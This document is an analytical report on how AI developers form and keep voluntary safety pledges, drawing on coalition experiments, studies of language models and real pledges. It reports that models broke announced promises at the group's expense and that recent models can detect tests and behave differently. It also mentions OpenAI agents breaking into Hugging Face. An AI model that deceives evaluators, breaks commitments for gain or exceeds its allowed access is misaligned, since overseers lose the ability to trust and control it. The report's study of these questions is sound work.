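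How the members set the terms also affects who joins. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players formed a coalition if its rules made members do whatever was best for the members as a group. Players accepted a coalition more readily if its members negotiated the terms and the lowest proposal became binding. In the quadratic example, this change should make no difference, because identical signatories would all propose the level that the rules would otherwise have prescribed. Subjects may have preferred to negotiate because nobody could then force them to do more than they had offered. For AI developers, this favours a modest standard that every signatory helps set, though the lowest proposal could be very low if one of them cares little about safety.

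*Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* reports another experiment, in which coalitions grew when the public good was worth more. This contradicts a central result about stable coalitions, illustrated in the earlier examples, where making safety work cheaper could shrink a coalition. People also contributed more when they could form a coalition, and less when the return on their contributions was uncertain. If companies respond in the same way, better evidence that a safety measure works would encourage them to pay for it, and a more valuable measure would not necessarily attract fewer signatories.

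### Language models and promises they did not make

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that act for users with little supervision. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, would take the action they had publicly announced when they could privately choose another.

Shi and colleagues assigned each model an announced action rather than letting it choose one, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. They instructed the model in every game to maximise its final payout, and breaking the announcement carried no penalty. They tested every possible combination of announcements in six games, for groups of three, four and five players, and asked each model five times in each situation.

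On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of situations. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made almost no difference.

This average mixes harmful betrayals with sensible changes of plan. In the weakest-link game, each player receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If a model announced an effort of 5 and another player announced 2, the model would lose 4 by keeping its word. By dropping to 2, it would earn 2 and leave nobody else worse off. In the public goods game, by contrast, each player has five tokens, and the group equally shares one and a half times the total its members contribute. A player in a group of three gets back only half of each token it contributes, so it gains by breaking any promise to contribute, at the others' expense.

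Shi and colleagues separate these cases by measuring how often models took each kind of opportunity when it was available.

| Effect of breaking the announcement | How often models did so when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model does not gain and the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

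The 38.4% figure is the most relevant to a safety pledge because a developer that secretly cuts its testing also gains at the group's expense. The models were noticeably less willing to break a promise in this way than to break one harmlessly, even though their instructions mentioned only their own payout.

Another language model then rated the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken announcements. Most of that reasoning showed little or no sign of awareness that the choice broke a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of the payoff rather than deliberate deception. They acknowledge that the written reasoning may leave out some of what determines a model's choice.

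They argue that a model which abandons an assigned promise would probably abandon its own as well. That is uncertain, because a model might treat a promise in its instructions as a detail of the game but one it had just written as binding. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how AI agents follow instructions than of whether a company would honour a pledge. A company that let such agents negotiate for it could reduce the risk of broken promises by telling them to keep its commitments, not just to get the best deal.

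### People and models in a development race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an experiment that comes closer to AI development, though participants had no agreement to join. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they put participants recruited online in two-player races. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared the results.

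In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which advances them by 1 step, and Unsafe, which advances them by 1.5. Safe earns 1 point if the rival also chooses Safe and 0.6 otherwise. Unsafe earns 2.4 points if the rival chooses Safe and 2 otherwise. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. A winner, but not a loser, then risks losing everything it has earned. The probability of this loss is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

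These rules imply the following expected payoffs for a player that makes the same choice in every round. The last column gives the prediction of an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Predicted share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 99.2% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 1.9% |

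A player that is always Safe against an Unsafe rival gets only 5.4. At the two higher risks, each player would choose Safe if it expected the rival to do so, and Unsafe otherwise, as in a stag hunt. But players can also change course during the race. In a nine-round race at the highest risk, a single Unsafe choice against a rival that is always Safe wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 99. Because a small lead is so valuable, both players can keep choosing Safe only if each is ready to respond to the other's choices.

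People did not behave as the evolutionary model predicts. In the comparison Domingos and Han planned in advance, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to how often people chose Unsafe. In later, more exploratory analysis, people chose Unsafe more often if their rival had just done so or if they had fallen behind. The evolutionary model included only four simple strategies, none of which depended on who was ahead. People's behavior partly resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that falls behind races to catch up and the leader eases off.

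Pham and colleagues compared 340 of the human participants with seven models, using 60 sequences of play from each model against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

Players with similar averages behaved differently. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice but barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's, though their averages were almost the same. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, people displayed all eleven, whereas every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Some of that contrast is to be expected, because the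 human sequences came from 340 different decision-makers and Claude's came from 60 runs of the same model.

Instructions that described the company's executive as willing to take risks, rather than cautious, increased the models' Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's average in this game is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave for a company that gave it different instructions. Among people, scores on a separate test of risk appetite had almost no relation to how they played.

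It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. That model was not among the seven, which may have understood the game better. Races with three to five players showed no steady trend as the group grew, though the payoffs changed too. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and note that the game leaves out collective harm, regulation, communication and uncertainty about capabilities.

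### From small stakes to large companies

A student who misjudges a participation game loses a few dollars, whereas an AI developer could lose its market position. Companies might cooperate more or less than students do, depending on why the laboratory groups did better than predicted.

If subjects joined by mistake, companies with lawyers and analysts should make fewer such mistakes, and the theory's more pessimistic predictions may describe them better. If subjects joined out of goodwill, a chief executive may feel the same but has to justify the cost to investors. Resentment of free riders seems more likely to carry over to companies, since managers may be even less willing than students to accept a deal that leaves a direct competitor better off. Hong and Lim's favourable result is therefore weak evidence that developers would join more often than the theory predicts.

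Other features of experiments probably make cooperation look harder than it is for companies. Subjects are often strangers who play once, while developers deal with each other for years and know who their largest rivals are. Developers can also discuss an agreement for months, draft its terms and send staff to inspect each other's work, rather than just exchange messages before a game.

However, experimenters tell subjects what every outcome is worth and enforce their bargains, whereas AI developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are and may have no one to enforce the agreements they sign. The success of enforceable bargains in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a non-binding pledge would work.

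Experiments are more useful for comparing rules than for estimating how many companies would join. If some subjects stay out when the terms are prescribed but would join if they could negotiate them, an organiser of a safety agreement has some reason to let developers negotiate. But a rule that works for identical subjects could fail among companies of very different sizes.

Detemple and Kosfeld's result is especially relevant to AI because the number of frontier developers depends on how one defines the term. An agreement among the four leading companies would match the smallest groups in their experiment. With eight companies, it would be as large as the groups that almost never formed an institution. An organiser could start with the four leaders and admit others later, but the leaders would have to accept that some competitors were still outside the agreement.

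## What AI developers' voluntary pledges show about joining and compliance

Developers' pledges are harder to interpret than an experiment because we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without them, but they do involve the companies that the models are meant to describe. This section compares five episodes on the same questions: who could join and who did, whether the terms were set before or after companies joined, what companies lost by staying out, and whether signatories kept their promises.

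| Episode | Who joined | Timing of the terms | Cost of staying out | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies, in three rounds | Before joining | None stated | Public evidence for about half of the promised actions |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies from several countries | Broad aims before joining, details afterwards | None stated | Depends on rules that each company writes for itself |
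| EU code of practice (2025) | Most leading Western developers; Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter | Before joining | Showing compliance with the law some other way | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
| Anthropic's revised policy (February 2026) | Anthropic alone | Anthropic sets them | None | Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause |
| Evaluator pledges and White House accord (September 2026) | Two developers made the pledge; six companies signed the accord | Outline before joining, standards afterwards | None stated | Wide access at Anthropic, narrower access at OpenAI |

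### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

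Later signatories accepted almost the same text as the first seven, except for an important change to which models it covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company some way behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that weren't covered. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

This was a take-it-or-leave-it offer, whereas in the two-stage model the signatories bargain after joining. Fixed terms attract many signatories only if they require little. In the quadratic example, each developer does one unit of safety work without any agreement, so a pledge to do one unit would require no extra work. All five developers would sign it and keep it, but total safety would stay at five units, so full participation and compliance don't show that a pledge has improved safety.

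### What a score of 53% means

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 actions, each quoted from the original text, and gave a company one point for each action that its own published documents showed it had taken by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and action. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

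| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of these got full marks anyway |
| Public reports on models | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research on harm to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government |
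| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the commitment names |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures |

The two average scores for model weights are both low. They differ because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in the paper's summary but full marks in the detailed scores.

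A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish what they had done, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The researchers also scored some commitments generously. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

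Wang and colleagues find that earlier signatories scored higher, with averages of 69% for the July 2023 group and 45% for the September group. They also find that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. These patterns largely overlap because the July group consisted of those six companies plus Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score suggests that being a large frontier developer, or belonging to the forum, mattered more than signing early.

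### Seoul: common aims, separate terms

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI and companies from outside the United States, such as France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Wang and colleagues summarise the pledge's aims as better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency for outsiders.

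Each company's central promise was to publish its own safety framework, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do to stay below that level. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release a model.

This pledge has a participation stage but no real bargaining stage, because each signatory chooses its own terms. In the quadratic example, a developer choosing only its own level picks one unit, the same as if it had never signed. If the lowest proposal became binding on everyone, as in the experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, each developer would propose five units, because a higher proposal could raise its rivals' effort as well as its own. The Seoul commitments do not tie one company's terms to another's in this way, which helps explain how companies as different as Anthropic and Zhipu could sign the same document.

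Separate frameworks also make "compliance" hard to define. A company with lenient thresholds can keep its promise more easily than one with strict thresholds, so it would look better in a simple count of promises kept. Comparing what each framework would have required for the same model would be more useful.

### The EU code: when outsiders still face the law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers general-purpose AI models in Europe. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. Independent experts drafted it after wide consultation. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models.

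OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI still had to obey the law, but they had to show compliance in some other way for the parts they hadn't signed.

In a hypothetical example, meeting the Act's duties without the code costs a developer $3 million, with a 20% chance of a dispute with regulators that costs another $5 million, so the expected cost of not signing is $4 million. If following the code costs $3.6 million and prevents the dispute, the developer signs. If it thinks the chance of a dispute is only 10%, the expected cost of not signing falls to $3.5 million and it refuses. Neither decision depends on how many rivals have signed.

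A refusal in these circumstances is mostly a judgement about legal risk, and the two-stage model explains little of it. A company that refuses the code must still obey the law, even if other companies have signed. Part of Meta's complaint was that the code goes beyond the law. Free riding could return for any measures that do, because if they make everyone safer, a company that refuses them benefits from the signatories' work.

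xAI's choice is impossible in the basic model, where a developer either joins or stays out. Dividing an agreement into chapters can bring in a company that would have refused the whole. Suppose that signing the safety chapter is worth $200,000 to one developer, while the other two chapters together would cost it $700,000. It would reject the complete code but accept the safety chapter. Another developer might gain $600,000 from the safety chapter and lose $200,000 from the rest. It would have signed everything if it had to, but now signs only one chapter. Organisers have to weigh the reluctant companies they gain against the willing ones that choose only what suits them.

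The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models only in August 2026. Four months is too short to tell whether the threat of a fine makes signatories more reliable than they were under the White House commitments.

### A promise to pause, if far enough ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. It used to include a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

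Nobody else could join or refuse this promise, so the episode has no participation stage. Anthropic was deciding whether to keep a burdensome promise when its rivals had made no equivalent one. Changing the policy openly differs from breaking it in secret, because rivals could see the new policy and respond to it.

There is a reasonable case for the condition. If the danger depends on the developer furthest ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a pause by one of two equally advanced developers may do little more than put the other in the lead.

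But developers most need a pause in a close race, which is exactly when the condition releases them from the promise. If every leading developer adopted the condition, none would stop in a close race, even if all of them preferred a joint pause to a joint race. Anthropic says it expects it would join a verified pause by the other leading developers, which partly solves this problem, provided that somebody can organise one.

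The revised policy also leaves Anthropic to judge when it has reached its own thresholds, and outsiders can dispute that judgment but cannot overrule it. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and in November 2026 METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's findings by saying that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

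### The evaluator pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators the access an employee would have.

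The simple free-rider model does not predict Altman's reply. If Anthropic's openness benefited everybody, OpenAI could have benefited without being open itself. The reply makes more sense if a developer that stays out loses trust. The pledge would then be more like a trade bloc, which mainly benefits its members, than like clean air, which benefits everyone. The reply also makes sense if promising took little effort and the burden would come later. Both explanations predict the same tweet in September, but they predict different behaviour afterwards.

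In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

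OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developer intends. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

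NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In the full story, which HeadTopics republished, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

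At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had neither delivered nor ruled out the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The criticism was possible because his promise was specific. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the same programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which requires much less.

A developer that meant to cut corners would gladly promise to be careful if its rivals would believe the promise, but it would be reluctant to promise evaluators access, because they might expose it. Rivals can therefore learn something about a developer's intentions from its decision to give evaluators access, provided that the evaluators see enough and can publish what they find.

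Both conditions are in doubt. A Reuters report carried by NDTV found that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their reviewers, so a reviewer that wants to be invited back may be reluctant to criticize them.

METR's study of Anthropic's research illustrates the difficulty. McCandlish says the study began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, but it raised the same conflict over secrecy. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish admitted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the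 details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but a dishonest developer could give the same reasons to hide something else.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

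The accord is the closest of the five to the two-stage model. The companies joined first and agreed to meet regularly afterwards to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. In the quadratic example, bargaining after joining gave members a reason to stay, because the others would do less if one left. That reason applies here only if the meetings produce standards that depend on who has signed. If each company keeps choosing its own controls and auditor, the accord will work like the Seoul commitments, and its members will lose nothing by leaving.

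Other assumptions of the model do not hold at all. No outside authority enforces the accord, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It includes no penalty for refusing to join, and Microsoft and Amazon can adopt the same controls without signing. The signatories also differ greatly. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a promise to control frontier models is probably a much smaller burden for it than for OpenAI.

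Two signatories had announced external evaluators by the end of November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic cited both the accord and its own earlier pledge. Under the accord, evaluators are meant to find out whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but neither announcement shows whether these evaluators can do that.

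### Signing to keep regulators away

A government that wants a voluntary agreement can often impose compulsory rules if companies refuse. This gives companies a reason to sign that has little to do with the shared safety benefit.

In the quadratic example, the threat of a law can get all five developers to sign a pledge, but only a modest one. Suppose each developer expects a law that would cost it $6 million, and each signature cuts the chance of that law by 10 percentage points. Signing is then worth $600,000 to the developer that signs. A pledge to do two units of safety work instead of one costs each developer a net $500,000, so all five sign, and total safety rises from five units to ten. A pledge to do three units costs a net $2 million, so nobody signs.

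Avoiding the law is a shared benefit because the law would apply to every developer. Each signature is worth $3 million to the five developers together, but the one that signs counts only its own $600,000. If three signatures would satisfy legislators, the other two developers could avoid the law without signing. A government's threat is more effective if it promises to drop the law only if every developer signs, as in the earlier example based on Brau and Carraro's work, because any one developer's refusal would then bring in the law.

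All this assumes that developers keep the pledges they sign. If legislators can count signatures but cannot see how much safety work developers do, each developer can promise two units of work, do one, and get the same protection from regulation as if it had done both.

The 2023 commitments fit this account fairly well. They were to apply until regulation covered the same issues, and when the Biden administration announced them, it said it would also take "decisive action" to protect Americans. The 2026 accord fits less well, because the Trump administration had been encouraging companies to police themselves and its threat of regulation was weaker. The companies may have been thinking about future regulation, since a company that helps to write the standard now has some influence over a later law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry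 Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

A pledge to one government does not bind another. OpenAI had signed the federal accord, but California still sued it in the week that it announced its assessors. The state's attorney general cited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, and other cases in which he said OpenAI had lost control of its systems.

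### Telling the explanations apart

The theory predicts broad participation on easy terms when the terms are fixed in advance. The same pattern would appear if companies pledged to do things they already did, or signed to prevent regulation. These explanations can all be true at once. They differ in what would have happened without the pledge, which a list of signatories doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues searched for what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for something it had started before it signed. Researchers who knew when companies adopted each practice could score the same 30 actions as of June 2023 and see how much changed after signing.

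Even a large change might have happened without the pledge. Suppose the signatories' average score rose from 40% to 53%, while the average for similar companies that never signed rose from 35% to 46%. The pledge would then explain only about 2 of the signatories' 13 points of improvement. Similar companies are hard to find because most of the large American developers signed within two months of each other. Apple signed a year after the first group and could serve as a comparison for that year, but a single company with an unusual business is weak evidence.

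Which promises companies kept also supports the view that the commitments changed little. A company that signs only what suits it should do well on actions that are profitable anyway and badly on the rest. Every company in the study described what its model could do, which also helps to sell it. Few showed that they had a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights, and none scored the point for helping citizens understand AI. Secrecy around security may account for part of this pattern.

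Researchers could test whether the threat of regulation contributed to compliance by looking at what happened after the threat receded. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place. The study's evidence ends three weeks before the revocation. If the same companies scored lower on the same actions in 2026, the threat was probably part of the reason they had complied. If their scores held up, habit, customers or real concern about safety would be better explanations.

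Lobbying offers another test. A developer that signs a pledge to prevent a law should oppose any bill that would make the pledge compulsory. A developer that keeps a burdensome pledge has reason to support the bill, because it would impose the same burden on developers that didn't sign or don't comply. The test is imperfect, because a developer might also support a law that is easy for large companies to obey and hard for small ones.

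The evidence on the 2026 pledges is mixed. Well before September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and given METR access to their most capable internal models. To that extent, four of the accord's six signatories were promising something they had already tried. The team that METR placed inside Anthropic went further. Anthropic bargained hard over publication before giving up any veto over the findings, which suggests that the concession was a burden, since companies rarely bargain hard over promises they expect to be easy to keep.

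### What weak pledges can still do

Supporters of voluntary pledges can accept most of this criticism and still argue that a pledge is useful if it spreads good practice, produces information or prepares the way for law, even when it does not change behaviour much in its first year.

There is some evidence that good practice spreads. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports to help its members implement the Seoul frameworks. Altman's promise followed Anthropic's within hours, so one company's offer can become the standard people use to judge another.

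Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside what it has done to meet them. They recommend that future agreements require something similar from every signatory, such as a report after six months. The public would know much less about the pace of research inside Anthropic if the company had not let METR in. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo say publicly what it could not examine, so readers will know where its findings are weak.

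Pledges may be most valuable as drafts of later rules. The 2023 commitments asked companies with very different businesses to do the same things, including some that had few models of their own to protect. When the White House obtained commitments in 2024 against sexual images made without consent, it gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks suited to their platforms. The dispute over "employee-level access" has similarly helped show that a future law on embedded evaluators would have to specify whether they can read internal messages, speak to staff without permission and publish over the company's objections. Few people would have thought to ask about all three before OpenAI's programme fell short.

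A public pledge can also do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that it can create the impression of significant effort when nothing has changed. Legislators who believe a company is making that effort may postpone a law that would have done more.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares developers' voluntary commitments with five other ways of governing AI, including American rules for medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Rost considers the voluntary commitments the weakest in design of the six, but includes them because they are the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. One test, accountability, has three parts: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help outsiders observe a company and might get it to explain itself, but none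 of the voluntary pledges gives anyone the power to impose consequences.

Rost doubts that disclosure is enough even for the first part. Recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an evaluator with complete access to the company could still be wrong about the model. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether the problems at the frontier come from weak institutions or from systems too capable for their overseers to assess. Turning a pledge into law would repair a weak institution, but a law that relied on the same tests would be as vulnerable as the pledge to models that behave differently when tested.
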